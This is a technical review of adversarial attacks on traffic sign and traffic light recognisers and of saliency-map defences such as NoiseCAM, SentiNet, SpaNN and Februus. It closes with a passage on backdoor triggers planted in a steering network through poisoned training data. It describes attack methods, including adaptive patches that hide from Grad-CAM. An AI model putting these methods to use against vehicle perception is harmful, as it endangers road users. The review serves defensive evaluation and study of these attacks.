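In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Hamon and Junklewitz (2023) of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre treat an attack on a sign recogniser as a problem in security risk assessment. They define risk as the likelihood of an event multiplied by its impact. The rooftop laser tests show why both factors matter. Red was misread as green in 21% of attempts and green as red in 45%. If attackers tried both equally often, turning red to green would still be the greater risk as long as running a red light did more than about 2.2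 times the harm of an unnecessary stop.

An attack's success rate is only one part of its likelihood, because it covers only attacks that are attempted. Hamon and Junklewitz therefore assess how feasible an attack is, which they divide into reproducibility and applicability. Reproducibility is whether someone else can repeat the attack from the published description or code. Missing weights, undocumented settings and random steps in training can prevent this. Applicability is whether a malicious person could carry out the attack under real conditions. Hamon and Junklewitz illustrate the method with the white-box form of GRAPHITE, a published technique for making patches that fool sign recognisers. They chose it partly because its code and documentation were good enough to work with.

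They also cite the argument that threat models based on very small pixel changes can be of limited use for practical security. This criticism applies to the traffic-light experiments on stored images, where the attacker has no stated way to get the changes into a car.

The traffic-light attacks rank differently on these two criteria than on success rate. Tang and colleagues reached 100%, but against a car that relies on satellite positioning alone, with an attacker following it and a second light showing green in view. The laser attack needs only modest equipment and no tracking, but its best results come from a dim room and an old type of bulb. The patch attack has published code, which helps reproducibility, but no success rate to compare new results against. It also requires cloudy weather and a conspicuous board mounted at a junction with only one light.

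Hamon and Junklewitz add that protection against an attack on a neural network need not involve AI, though it may cost money or restrict how people can use the system. One example is the second traffic light that defeated the patch in the ATLAS trial.

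## Detecting attacks from saliency maps of single images

A saliency map can only be used to detect an attack if software can evaluate it, because nobody in a moving car has time to look at it. The detector therefore has to reduce each map to a number and compare that number with a threshold. Some published studies only show pairs of maps, without computing a number or setting a threshold.

Jain (2023), in *Adversarial Attack on YOLOv5 for Traffic and Road Sign Detection*, trained an object detector on 29 classes of signs and signals, attacked it with seven methods, and made Grad-CAM maps before and after each attack. In three examples the network gave a wrong label, and in others it found nothing. Jain interprets the maps as showing that the attacked network no longer relied on the features of the correct class and sometimes responded to another region. Because there is only one image per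 attack, the maps are useful at most for an audit.

Two of Jain's examples show problems that an alarm must handle. In one, an attack made the network read a "keep right" sign, which it had identified with 83% confidence, as a stop sign with 88% confidence, so a check for low confidence would have missed it. In the other, FGSM made the network fail to detect a traffic signal at all, so a check that works by explaining the network's reading would have no reading to explain.

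### How NoiseCAM works

*NoiseCAM* (Tan, Renkhoff and colleagues, 2023) proposes making two saliency maps from the same layer and subtracting one from the other. The first map gives each feature map a single weight for the whole image, while the second gives every cell its own weight. Tan and colleagues argue that the first contains both the real evidence for the class and traces of the attack, while the second contains only the real evidence, so the difference should show only the attack.

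Both maps start from the same gradients. Write Aᵏ for the k-th feature map, as before, and gᵏᵢⱼ for the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to the cell in row i and column j. The first map comes from Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM that copes better with several objects in one image. It gives each cell a coefficient

$$a^k_{ij}=\frac{(g^k_{ij})^2}{2(g^k_{ij})^2+S^k\,(g^k_{ij})^3}$$

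where Sᵏ is the sum of all the values in the feature map. Adding up the positive gradients, each multiplied by its coefficient, gives the weight of the whole feature map:

$$w^k=\sum_{i,j}a^k_{ij}\,\max(0,\,g^k_{ij})$$

The second map comes from LayerCAM, which uses the positive part of the gradient at each cell as that cell's weight. NoiseCAM subtracts this local weight from the global one, multiplies the result by the feature map, adds up all the feature maps and keeps the positive part:

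$$N_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k\big(w^k-\max(0,\,g^k_{ij})\big)A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

A single feature map with invented values shows what this picks out. Let

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad g=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\0.5&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The values in A sum to 4. The cell with gradient 2 has the coefficient 4/(8 + 32) = 0.1, and the cell with gradient 0.5 has the coefficient 0.25/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.25. The negative gradients drop out, so the global weight is 0.1 × 2 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.325. Subtracting the local weights and multiplying by A gives

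$$\begin{pmatrix}-3.35&0\\-0.175&0.325\end{pmatrix}\ \longrightarrow\ N=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0.325\end{pmatrix}$$

The noise map is bright only in the bottom right cell, where the feature map is active although more activity would lower the class score. NoiseCAM therefore finds activity there that does not support the predicted label. An attack might well cause such activity, but so might a busy background or a smear of dirt. The formulas do not distinguish these causes, so experiments are needed to show whether the method can tell them apart.

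The last step is to decide from the map whether the image has been attacked. Tan and colleagues count the separate clusters of bright cells and raise an alarm if there are more than three. A later test on traffic signs instead computes one score per map and compares it with a threshold, a difference that matters a great deal.

### The original test on photographs

Tan and colleagues tested NoiseCAM with the VGG-16 network on ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs in 1,000 categories. They ran DLFuzz, a white-box attack, on 5,000 images, and it succeeded on 48% of them. For each attacked image, they made a copy with random Gaussian noise of the same mean and spread, which is a fairer comparison than clean images alone.

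In the published example, the attack made the network classify a space shuttle as a lampshade. The noise map was bright for the attacked image but blank for the clean photograph and the one with random noise.

Tan and colleagues compared NoiseCAM with another explanation-based check, which estimates how an image's noise ought to affect the saliency map. It first cleans the image by compressing it and treats what was removed as noise. It then adds at least 50 samples of random noise with the same statistics to the cleaned image, and measures how far the saliency map moves each time. If the original image moves the map much further than the random noise does, the check raises an alarm. They found this check unreliable. NoiseCAM was more accurate overall and caught more attacks, and its performance hardly changed as they scaled the attack from a quarter to four times its original strength.

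The NoiseCAM paper reports these comparisons in a chart, without stating the rates. It describes NoiseCAM as impervious to random noise, yet NoiseCAM labelled unmanipulated images correctly less often than the rival check did, so it must have raised more false alarms, even though the maps in the printed example are blank.

The choice of attack may also have helped NoiseCAM. DLFuzz was originally built to test software for hidden faults, so it is designed both to change the label and to activate as many additional neurons as possible. This extra activity probably makes its attacks easier for NoiseCAM to detect than attacks that only change the label. Tan and colleagues did not report testing NoiseCAM against an attacker who knew about it.

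### The test on traffic signs

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested NoiseCAM on GTSRB in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Explainable AI for Adversarial Attack Detection*. One of them had also worked on the original study, so the team had no obvious reason to want the method to fail. The detailed figures are in a January 2026 preprint, and the peer-reviewed version appeared in *Mathematics* in March.

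They trained a small three-block convolutional network on 32×32-pixel images. It classified 90.3% of clean test signs correctly, well below the human average on the same benchmark. They then used FGSM at four strengths to attack signs the network had classified correctly. More than 80% of the attacks succeeded at moderate strengths, and nearly all did at the highest.

The researchers compared three checks: NoiseCAM, NoiseCAM's first, globally weighted map alone, and the classifier's confidence in its own label. They set the thresholds on noisy validation images.

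| Check | Accuracy | ROC AUC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoiseCAM | 51.8–52.9% | 0.52–0.53 | 32.3–45.2% |
| Globally weighted map alone | 49.3–49.4% | 0.50–0.55 | not stated |
| Classifier's confidence | 57.1–67.1% | 0.78–0.83 | above 90% |

NoiseCAM was barely better than guessing. Its recall also fell from 45.2% against the weakest attack to 32.3% against the strongest. A useful alarm should catch more of the stronger attacks, because they change the image more and fool the network more often.

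The maps suggest why. Pan and colleagues show examples for two speed-limit signs in which the attack succeeded but, contrary to the premise of the defence, the NoiseCAM map stayed on the sign's digits and edges. The bright areas became slightly dimmer and more spread out, but the maps still looked much like those of clean signs.

In the table, the confidence check separated attacked from unattacked signs far better than the saliency maps did, with the same small network and the same 32-pixel images. The attacks had therefore changed the network's output in a clearly detectable way, but the saliency maps did not show this change.

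### Inconsistencies in the study

Some of the preprint's descriptions of its results do not match its numbers. The method's accuracy was about 53%, but the abstract says it identified attacked inputs in about 53% of cases, which sounds like recall. Recall never exceeded 45.2% in any test. The text also says the confidence check was less accurate overall than the saliency methods, but the check's accuracy of 57.1% to 67.1% was higher than any of theirs.

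It is also unclear which attack some of the results concern. The method section describes DLFuzz, which the original study used, and reports that it succeeded on 52% of the images, but the results section refers to FGSM. The revised abstract of *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Explainable AI for Adversarial Attack Detection* names only FGSM and repeats the accuracy and AUC ranges in the table, so at least those ranges seem to come from FGSM. The sign test therefore did not repeat the original test under the same kind of attack. If NoiseCAM depends on the extra activity that DLFuzz creates, the change of attack may explain part of its failure on signs.

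In a separate test, for which the preprint does not name the attack, the results were even worse, with an accuracy of 44.0%, a recall of 38.1%, a precision of 43.2% and an ROC AUC of 0.392. Pan and colleagues set the threshold at the median score of the images with random noise. Half of those images score above the median, so the rule necessarily gives false alarms on 50% of noisy images. The published figures are consistent with this. On a test with equal numbers of attacked and unattacked images, a recall of 38.1% and a precision of 43.2% imply that the rule flagged 50% of the unattacked ones.

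Tan and colleagues originally used the median to judge which layers of the network an attack disturbs more than random noise does, and a midpoint is a reasonable reference for that purpose. They did not use it to decide when NoiseCAM should raise an alarm.

An AUC below 0.5 means that attacked images tended to get lower scores than unattacked ones. If a low score raised the alarm instead, the AUC would be 1 − 0.392 = 0.608, higher than NoiseCAM achieved in any of the FGSM tests. This suggests that the score reflected a real difference between the two groups, but that the rule used it in the wrong direction. It does not show that the reversed rule works, because the direction was chosen after seeing the results, and a fair test would need new images.

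One possible reason is how Pan and colleagues computed the score. The method section suggests averaging the noise map, but the results section uses a "top-K concentration ratio", presumably the share of the map's brightness in its K brightest cells. If attacks make the map more diffuse, as in the printed examples, this ratio falls, and a rule that flags only high scores would miss the attacks.

Two of the preprint's formulas also differ from the original ones. The coefficient aᵏᵢⱼ appears without its powers, so the gradient cancels out and every cell gets the same value. The formula for the noise map adds up all the cells, which would produce a single number instead of a map. These are probably typing errors, but if the software contained them too, the test did not evaluate NoiseCAM. The preprint predates peer review, and the journal version may have corrected some of these points.

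Despite all this, the main finding is believable. If half the test images were attacked, the precision and recall for the weakest and strongest FGSM attacks give almost exactly the stated accuracies of 51.8% and 52.9%. The result suggests that this version of NoiseCAM, with this score and this small network, does not work as an attack detector for traffic signs, but it is weaker evidence about saliency checks in general.

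### What the false-alarm rate means on the road

The preprint does not state a false-alarm rate for the FGSM tests, but precision and recall determine it. On a test with equal numbers of attacked and unattacked images, precision P equals R/(R + F), where R is the recall and F the false-alarm rate. Solving for F at the strongest attack, where precision was 0.55 and recall 0.323, gives

$$F=R\cdot\frac{1-P}{P}=0.323\times\frac{0.45}{0.55}\approx 0.26$$

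NoiseCAM flagged 32% of the attacked signs and 26% of the unattacked ones. Random flagging at the same overall rate would have flagged 29% of each.

If 10 in every 100,000 signs were attacked, as in the earlier example, NoiseCAM would catch about 3 of the 10 attacked signs and flag about 26,400 unattacked ones. Only about 0.01% of its alarms would be real.

The confidence check performs little better at the threshold that Pan and colleagues chose. Its recall was above 90%, but its accuracy of 57.1% to 67.1% implies that it flagged at least 56% of the unattacked signs. Its AUC of 0.78 to 0.83 shows that a stricter threshold could reduce false alarms while losing some recall. This would hardly help NoiseCAM, whose AUC is 0.53. The confidence check is also weak against attacks that aim for a confident wrong answer, as in Jain's "keep right" example.

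### Why some signs did better than others

Pan and colleagues also computed the AUC separately for each of the 43 classes. At the strongest attack, it was between about 0.73 and 0.76 for the ban on vehicles over 3.5 tons, the 60 km/h limit and the no-passing sign, but near or below 0.35 for the 20 km/h limit, road works and keep left. Classes with a high AUC at one attack strength generally had a high AUC at the others.

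The researchers attribute the good results to bold outlines, strong contrast and a central symbol, and the bad ones to complex pictures or too few training images. The outlines can't fully explain the results, because the 20 and 60 km/h signs have the same red ring and differ only in a digit. The number of training images is a more plausible explanation, since Pan and colleagues note that the 20 km/h sign is rare in the training set and that several other speed limits are among the most common classes. They did not test either explanation, for example by training on equal numbers of each sign.

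An AUC of 0.35 is as far from guessing as one of 0.65, though they describe the low values as weak detection. An attack lowers the score for the signs with low values and raises it for the 60 km/h sign. Pooling classes with opposite effects would push the overall AUC towards 0.5, which may partly explain why it looks so close to chance.

The obvious fix is a separate rule for each class, but the car would have to choose the rule by the sign's class, and it has only the label that the network gave. If an attack makes the network label a 20 km/h sign as 60 km/h, the car would apply the rule for 60.

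The general reasons Pan and colleagues give for the failure are the low resolution, changes in brightness, the shallow network and the high level of noise in GTSRB images. Resolution certainly limits the map. The VGG-16 layer that Tan and colleagues used has 112 by 112 cells, whereas a network with an input of 32 by 32 pixels starts with at most about 1,000 cells and loses three quarters of them at each of its three pooling steps. If low resolution is the main cause, attacks on traffic lights would be even harder to detect, because the average light in the BSTLD dataset measures only 11 by 23 pixels. But the study did not vary the resolution or the network, and a different saliency check has done well on equally small images.

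### Comparing the maps of two labels

Sim and Song (2025), in *A Generalized Framework for Adversarial Attack Detection and Prevention Using Grad-CAM*, compare an image's saliency map with a second map, made for the label that the image probably had before any attack. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes such as cats, dogs and trucks. They enlarged the photographs from 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224. None of their results concerns traffic signs or lights.

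The method works in four steps:

1. The classifier labels the image, say as "truck". This is label A.
2. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, produces a cleaned copy. A second classifier labels the copy, say as "automobile". This is label B.
3. Grad-CAM makes one map for label A and one for label B, and the software takes the ten brightest points of each.
4. The software measures whether the two sets of points lie apart. If they do, it raises an alarm.

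For the last step, Sim and Song use the silhouette coefficient, a standard measure of how well points fall into groups. For each point, a is the average distance to the other points of its own map and b the average distance to the points of the other map:

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

If a point is on average 2 pixels from the other points in its group and 10 pixels from those in the other group, s is (10 − 2)/10 = 0.8. If the two groups overlap completely, s is about zero or slightly negative. The detector raises an alarm if the average s is above zero.

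The researchers used three classifiers and five white-box attacks, including FGSM and PGD. Accuracy ranged from 87% to 95%, depending on the attack and the classifier. They trained the cleaning network on images attacked with either FGSM or PGD, but it also worked against the other attacks.

They compared it with several existing checks on the same images. One, which also uses Grad-CAM, adjusts the brightness, lays the saliency map faintly over the image and raises an alarm if the label then changes. It caught 74% to 81% of the attacks made with two methods that look for the smallest effective change, but only 6% to 9% of those made with PGD. A saliency check tested on one kind of attack may therefore be nearly useless against another, so results that rest on FGSM alone call for caution.

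It is hard to tell how much of Sim and Song's success comes from the saliency maps. They describe making both maps from the input image, so if labels A and B agree, the two maps should be identical. The two sets of ten points then coincide, the silhouette coefficient is −0.1, and the detector raises no alarm. It can raise an alarm only when the labels differ, and a much simpler check would raise one whenever they do. Sim and Song do not report how well that simpler check performs. Their examples of failure are consistent with alarms depending on the labels. The detector missed attacks when the cleaning step had not restored the label, and it raised false alarms between similar classes such as cats and dogs.

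Sim and Song do not state the false-alarm rate either, but from their counts of attacked and clean images it works out to between 5.5% and 10.6%, depending on the version. That is far lower than NoiseCAM's rate on signs, though the classes here are very different from each other. Some traffic signs, such as speed limits, differ in only a single digit, so a blurred copy of an unattacked image could easily get a different label. The cleaned copies are rather poor, with a structural similarity to the original of only about 0.5, where 1 means identical.

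The five attacks are designed to fool the classifier, without accounting for the check. Sim and Song added a test with AutoAttack, a package of four strong attacks, and reported more than 91% accuracy in what they call real-world scenarios. Like the other five attacks, AutoAttack edits stored images and is not designed to evade the defence. The limit on its changes was also nearly ten times larger than in the FGSM and PGD tests. An adaptive attacker would try to fool the classifier and the cleaning network together, so that both labels agree and the check raises no alarm.

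### SHAP signatures

Another approach trains a second network to recognise abnormal explanations. Gil Fidel, Ron Bitton and Asaf Shabtai proposed this in 2020 in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*. They compute SHAP values for the units in the classifier's inner layers instead of for regions of the image. These values form a signature, a list of how much each unit contributed to the output. They then train the second network to distinguish the signatures of clean images from those of attacked images.

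A trained attack detector can learn that an attack raises the score for some classes and lowers it for others, whereas NoiseCAM has to assume in advance that the score rises. This approach also keeps the evidence against a class, which Grad-CAM deletes in its last step. However, a signature is not a picture, so an engineer can't look at it to see what went wrong.

Fidel and colleagues report high detection accuracy, including against attack methods left out of the training. They used the CIFAR-10 and MNIST datasets, so the results do not cover traffic signs or lights. MNIST is an especially easy case because its small images show handwritten digits on a plain background, without the glare, blur and dirt that a car's camera picks up. The attacks were existing methods for fooling a classifier, and none was designed to evade a detector as well.

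### A defence on signs without explanations

An autoencoder can also detect attacks by itself, which provides a baseline for comparison on GTSRB. *One Possible Path Towards a More Robust Task of Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) describes one trained only on clean signs. It learns to reconstruct these well, so a large difference between an image and its reconstruction suggests manipulation. The study's classifier correctly identified 98.8% of clean signs, but only 25.5% under FGSM at the highest strength.

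At that strength, the autoencoder had a recall of 93.9% and a precision of 94.9%, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 5% if half the images were attacked. The corresponding figures for NoiseCAM were 32% and 26% at the same nominal strength on the same benchmark, although with a weaker classifier and smaller images. But the autoencoder worked poorly against faint attacks, because it can reconstruct a slightly altered sign almost as easily as a clean one.

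To catch these, the study tried a second version that rebuilds the feature maps of the classifier's last convolutional layer instead of the image. It detected 72% of the weakest attacks and 100% of the strongest, with a false-alarm rate of about 70%. The study calls this rate acceptable because a missed attack is dangerous, while a false alarm only makes the car cautious. That argument is hard to accept when the car would become cautious at about seven of every ten ordinary signs. If the same threshold applied throughout, the check barely distinguished the weakest attacks from clean signs, since it flagged 72% of attacked signs and about 70% of clean ones.

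A version trained to turn attacked signs back into clean ones raised the classifier's accuracy by about 10 percentage points against FGSM and 30 against PGD at the attack strengths where it helped most. The classifier still misread many signs.

The results are easier to compare if every check is assumed to have the same attack rate, here a hypothetical one in 10,000 images. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published figures, assuming equal numbers of attacked and clean images where a study doesn't give the numbers.

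| Check | Images | Recall | False-alarm rate | False alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoiseCAM, strongest FGSM attack | Signs | 32% | 26% | 8,200 |
| Classifier's confidence, Pan and colleagues | Signs | above 90% | at least 56% | at least 6,200 |
| Sim and Song, version with fewest false alarms, PGD attack | Everyday objects | 94% | 5.5% | 590 |
| Image autoencoder, strongest attack | Signs | 94% | 5% | 540 |
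| Feature-map autoencoder, strongest attack | Signs | 100% | 70% | 7,000 |

A check with 94% recall would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%, roughly 500 times lower than the best in the table, for half of its alarms to be real. That standard applies if an alarm makes the car brake or hand over control. A check with many false alarms could still be useful if the car responded with a harmless step that takes little computation, such as covering the suspicious region and reading the sign again.

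## Finding and masking adversarial patches with saliency maps

A defence that covers the suspicious region and classifies the sign again suits patches better than FGSM noise, which is spread across the whole image. If every part of a stop sign contributes equally to the label "stop" and a patch covers 5% of the sign, each part of the patch must count at least 19 times as much as an equal area of the sign to outweigh the remaining 95%. A saliency map should show this as a compact bright spot, unless the patch mainly suppresses the right label, as one of the patches under the construction-site light did.

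### SentiNet: pasting the region onto other images

A clean stop sign probably has a bright spot over its lettering on a saliency map, so a bright spot alone does not prove an attack. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) proposes checking whether the bright region also forces its label onto unrelated images, which an ordinary part of a scene rarely does. An adversarial patch should do this because attackers cannot control the distance, angle or light in which a camera sees it, and so usually want a patch that works on many images.

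SentiNet works in four steps:

1. The network labels the image, say as "warning sign". The software also cuts the image into pieces along its edges and textures, has the network label each piece, and keeps the two most confident other labels, such as "stop".
2. Grad-CAM makes a map for each label, and the software keeps the area that reaches at least 15% of the map's maximum. It then subtracts the areas for the other labels from the area for "warning sign", which ideally leaves a sticker without the lettering around it.
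3. The software pastes the remaining region onto 100 clean images and counts how many the network now labels "warning sign".
4. It fills the same region with random noise, pastes that onto the clean images, and records the network's average confidence.

The last step is necessary because a large region can cause errors simply by covering the object underneath. If the network stays confident when the region contains noise but changes its label when the region contains the suspicious pattern, the pattern is responsible. SentiNet learns the normal range of both measurements from clean images, so it needs no examples of attacks, and it flags any image that falls far enough outside that range.

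Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on traffic signs using an object detector with a hidden trigger. Other researchers had tampered with the detector's training data so that it mistook stop signs for warning signs only when they had a yellow flower on them. Chou and colleagues added the flower digitally to 145 cropped images of American stop signs. The flower fooled the detector on 134 of them, and SentiNet caught 114 of these, or 85%. SentiNet also flagged 19 of the 145 clean signs, a false-alarm rate of 13.1%.

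If one sign in 10,000 were attacked, SentiNet would raise about 1,500 false alarms for each attack it caught, far fewer than NoiseCAM (8,200) but more than the image autoencoder (540). The comparison is rough because the other two were tested on FGSM noise, while SentiNet was tested on a trigger that the network had been trained to respond to. A patch computed to fool an untampered sign recogniser might be harder or easier to detect.

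SentiNet did better on ordinary photographs than on traffic signs. A digital patch fooled an untampered network on 338 of 400 images, and SentiNet caught 98.5% of these attacks with a false-alarm rate of 4.8%. When a printed patch was filmed beside a banana, SentiNet caught 93.7% of the attacked frames and wrongly flagged 9.8% of the clean ones. Chou and colleagues attribute the weaker result on signs to a coarser saliency map, which had only 12 by 12 cells and so mixed the flower with parts of the sign. Another possible reason is that the lettering of a clean stop sign pushes the network towards "stop" when it is pasted onto other signs.

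The method was also too slow for driving. One check took about 2.5 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 35 metres. Cutting the image into pieces took most of that time. Neural networks can do this much faster, but Chou and colleagues warn that attackers can manipulate them too. They also suggest a majority vote over ten frames, which gave the right result throughout the banana video. At 2.5 seconds per frame, however, this would take 25 seconds.

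SentiNet can miss large patches. A partly transparent pattern covering more than roughly 35% of the image could still fool the network about 90% of the time without being detected, because the region SentiNet pasted onto each test image hid so much of it. This matters more for cropped signs than for whole street scenes, since a sticker takes up a much larger share of the crop.

Chou and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks. With control of every pixel, they could make the Grad-CAM map look however they wanted. When they could change only the patch, they could not move the bright spot elsewhere, but they could dim it. Dimming it made the patch less effective, and the best compromise fooled the network while hiding the patch from Grad-CAM in about 10% of images.

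### SpaNN: twenty thresholds instead of one

SentiNet's 15% threshold is a weak point, because a setting that separates patches from clean scenes in one dataset may fail in another. An attacker who knows the threshold can also design a patch to look normal at that setting. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) avoids relying on a single threshold by examining how the map changes across 20 of them.

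SpaNN makes its map by summing the output of the network's first convolutional layer over all the filters. The map shows where these early filters respond strongly, regardless of whether the network then classifies the sign as "stop" or "speed limit". It therefore doesn't explain the network's decision, although the paper calls its thresholds "saliency thresholds". SpaNN tests whether patches cause unusual activity inside a network, which is a different premise from the one behind Grad-CAM defences.

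At a threshold of 0.4, SpaNN keeps every cell with at least 40% of the strongest cell's activation. Suppose the strongest cell in a clean image has a value of 10 and much of the background has a value of 5. The cut-off is then 4, so SpaNN keeps the background. If a patch raises the maximum to 20, the cut-off rises to 8 and SpaNN removes it. This probably explains why the number of remaining cells falls at lower thresholds in attacked images than in clean ones.

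SpaNN then groups neighbouring cells into clusters of at least four. For each threshold, it records the number of remaining cells, the number of clusters, the average distance between points within a cluster, and how much that distance varies between clusters. This gives 80 numbers per image, from which a small neural network computes a score between 0 and 1. The procedure does not assume a particular number of patches, and the training images have only one patch per object or photograph.

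Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested SpaNN on four datasets, none of them of traffic signs or traffic lights. The patches in INRIA (photographs of people) and Pascal VOC (everyday objects) were meant to disrupt an object detector's boxes, while those in ImageNet and CIFAR-10 were meant to change a classifier's label. The table gives SpaNN's accuracy on successful attacks and on clean images, with the best competing method's in brackets.

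| Dataset | One patch | Two patches | Four patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA | 90.2% (87.9%) | 95.1% (92.6%) | not tested |
| Pascal VOC | 86.1% (80.5%) | 91.2% (83.5%) | not tested |
| ImageNet | 96.7% (97.7%) | 96.6% (83.0%) | 97.3% (88.7%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.8% (95.0%) | 98.8% (82.8%) | 99.8% (93.4%) |

SpaNN's main advantage is in detecting several patches at once. Themis, the best competing method on single ImageNet patches, covers one suspicious area at a time and raises an alarm if the network's output changes. Its accuracy fell from 97.7% with one patch to 63.9% with two, presumably because the second patch still fools the network while the first is covered. SpaNN also detects patches that fail to fool the network. On single ImageNet patches of this kind, its accuracy was 96.4%, compared with 59.2% for Themis.

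The patch in the INRIA test worked on only 23% of the 288 images, so the 90.2% is based on about 66 successful attacks. The false-alarm rate also can't be worked out from accuracy alone. With equal numbers of attacked and clean images, the 86.1% on Pascal VOC could mean that SpaNN caught 72% of the attacks without any false alarms, or that it caught all of them and flagged 28% of the clean images. The paper shows the detection and false-alarm rates only as curves in charts.

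Computing time rises almost in proportion to the number of thresholds but does not depend on the number of patches. Byrd Victorica and colleagues consider ten thresholds a good compromise. On INRIA, with a more effective patch, accuracy was 95.0% with four thresholds, 95.8% with ten, 97.6% with twenty and 96.5% with fifty. Clean images take a little longer than attacked ones, which matters because almost all the images a car processes are clean.

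In a test with adaptive patches, those that scored lower with SpaNN also became less effective, and their success rate fell faster than SpaNN's detection rate. A more practical limitation is that Byrd Victorica and colleagues had to retrain SpaNN for each dataset. A version trained only on clean images reached 93.8% on single ImageNet patches but 84.2% on Pascal VOC, where the standard version reached 95.7% against the same patch.

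Anyone adapting SpaNN to traffic lights would have to check whether it flags an ordinary lit lamp as a patch. At night, a lamp is a small, very bright area in a dark image and might produce the same kind of compact cluster as a patch. The first layer's finer map could help with distant lights, but it wouldn't remove this ambiguity.

### Covering the patch and reading again

SpaNN only raises an alarm, leaving repair to future work. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) instead repairs every image without deciding whether someone has attacked it. The paper argues that a car approaching a sign often cannot discard the image, because it has to decide in time.

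Februus uses Grad-CAM to find the region that contributes most to the predicted label and covers it with a neutral-coloured box. A second network fills in the box, and the original network classifies the result. The second network is trained on clean, unlabelled images with randomly shaped holes. During this training, two more networks learn to distinguish its output from real images, one using the filled area and the other using the whole image.

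Doan and colleagues report that Februus cut the attack success rate from 100% to nearly zero on four datasets, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. It worked for triggers covering up to 25% of the image. The hole has to be filled, because only covering the region lowered the network's performance by as much as 10%. As in SentiNet's sign test, the networks contained hidden triggers, so the results do not show how well Februus repairs an image when a patch attacks an untampered network.

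A stop sign with a flower sticker in the middle, the example that Doan and colleagues use, shows how an alarm and a repair could work together. The numbers here are invented. The network reads the sign as "speed limit" with a confidence of 0.92, and the Grad-CAM map for that label, scaled to a maximum of 1, is

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.1&0.1&0\\0.2&0.9&1.0&0.1\\0.1&0.7&0.8&0.2\\0&0.1&0.3&0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

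A threshold of 0.5 keeps the four cells in the middle. The software pastes this region onto 100 other signs, and the network labels 88 of them "speed limit". When the software fills the region with random noise instead, the network's average confidence stays at 0.85, so covering that part of the sign does not explain the errors, and the software raises an alarm.

It then covers the four cells with grey, and the filling network paints over them, guided by the red octagon that is still visible. On the second reading, the recognition network outputs "stop" with a confidence of 0.90, and the car prepares to stop.

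The result depends on the threshold. At SentiNet's threshold of 15%, the mask would grow to seven of the sixteen cells, so the filling network would have much less of the sign to work from. At 0.95, the mask would shrink to a single cell, and most of the sticker would remain visible.

### When the salient region is the sign itself

The stop sign is an easy case because its shape and colour identify it even without the lettering. On a clean 60 km/h sign, the network has to rely on the digits, so a mask based on saliency may well cover them. Covering the 6 leaves a red ring and a 0, which fit a limit of 20, 30, 50, 60, 70 or 80. The filling network might paint a convincing digit, but the rest of the sign doesn't show which one is correct. The repair could therefore cause a confident misreading of a sign that nobody had attacked and that the network had read correctly.

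SentiNet subtracts the saliency maps of other labels, which can protect the sign's own symbol, but only if the true label is one of those the software considers. On a clean sign, the predicted label is already the true one, so the subtraction doesn't protect the digits.

A traffic light's lit lamp carries its meaning, as the digits do on a sign. Masking the lamp leaves a dark housing, which the software would probably treat as unlit or unknown, and a network that fills in the masked area might add a lamp of another colour. A distant light may occupy only one cell of the saliency map, so the mask would cover the whole light. A board mounted under the light would be easier to mask separately, but only once the car was close enough for the board and the light to fall into different cells.

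Repairing only the flagged images would limit the damage. Suppose covering the salient region without filling it made the network misread 10% of clean signs, the worst loss that Doan and colleagues mention. Repairing 10,000 clean signs would then cause about 1,000 misreadings, whereas repairing only the 13.1% that SentiNet flagged would cause about 131. This estimate combines figures from different tests, but even 131 misreadings would be too many to accept for preventing one attack. Repair is therefore worthwhile only if the filling is very good, or if the car slows down when the two readings conflict instead of relying on the second.

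Some defences use Grad-CAM to find and mask the attacker's region, but Wang, Uddin and colleagues do almost the reverse in *Explainability-Driven Defense*, a paper for an AAAI symposium. Two of their three methods keep the salient region and delete or blur everything else. The third removes regions that a simple network relies on but a stronger network does not. They then retrain the simple network on the masked images so that it learns to ignore irrelevant detail. Applied directly to a stop sign with a sticker, the first two methods would keep the sticker and remove much of the sign.

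Wang and colleagues tested this on small photographs of everyday objects, using FGSM and PGD noise instead of patches. They highlight the blurred version's gain against PGD, but at the strongest setting its accuracy was only about what random guessing would give. It rose from 0% to 9.89% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and to about 1% on CIFAR-100, which has 100. The gains against FGSM were also small. For example, the version that removes unstable regions raised accuracy from 28.3% to 30.4% against the weakest attack. These results offer little support for the method even against noise, and the experiments didn't cover the repair of patched signs.

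Repair can also work on traffic signs without a saliency map. In *SSIM-Based Autoencoder Modeling to Defeat Adversarial Patch Attacks*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder to turn patched images of stop and speed-limit signs back into clean ones. They trained it alternately with a patch generator, which later in training targeted the autoencoder as well as the object detector. The patches lowered mean average precision (average precision averaged over the classes) to about 22%, and the autoencoder raised it to 91.46%. On clean images, one of their object detectors scored about 97% to 99%.

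Lee and colleagues attacked object detectors that had no hidden triggers, so their test is closer than the Februus test to the threat from a printed sticker. But their method needs to learn what patches look like, while Februus needs only clean images. A direct comparison would require running both methods on the same signs and patches and counting how many clean signs each one spoils.

### Hidden triggers in steering networks

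*Privacy-preserving Machine Learning Models for Traffic Forecasting* (Mahmoud and Isaac, 2025) studied whether explanations can also reveal hidden triggers in networks that steer a car directly. Unlike a network that reads signs or lights, a steering network takes the whole road scene as input and outputs an angle instead of a label, so there is no sign to repair or second label to compare.

Researchers trained a steering network on 33,808 images from a public driving dataset, tampering with part of the training data so that a trigger in the image would make the network steer about 45 degrees left or right, or almost straight ahead, whatever the road required. A visible trigger, a square patch at a fixed position near the edge of the image, worked in 88% of cases. An invisible trigger, a faint change spread over the image, worked in 92%.

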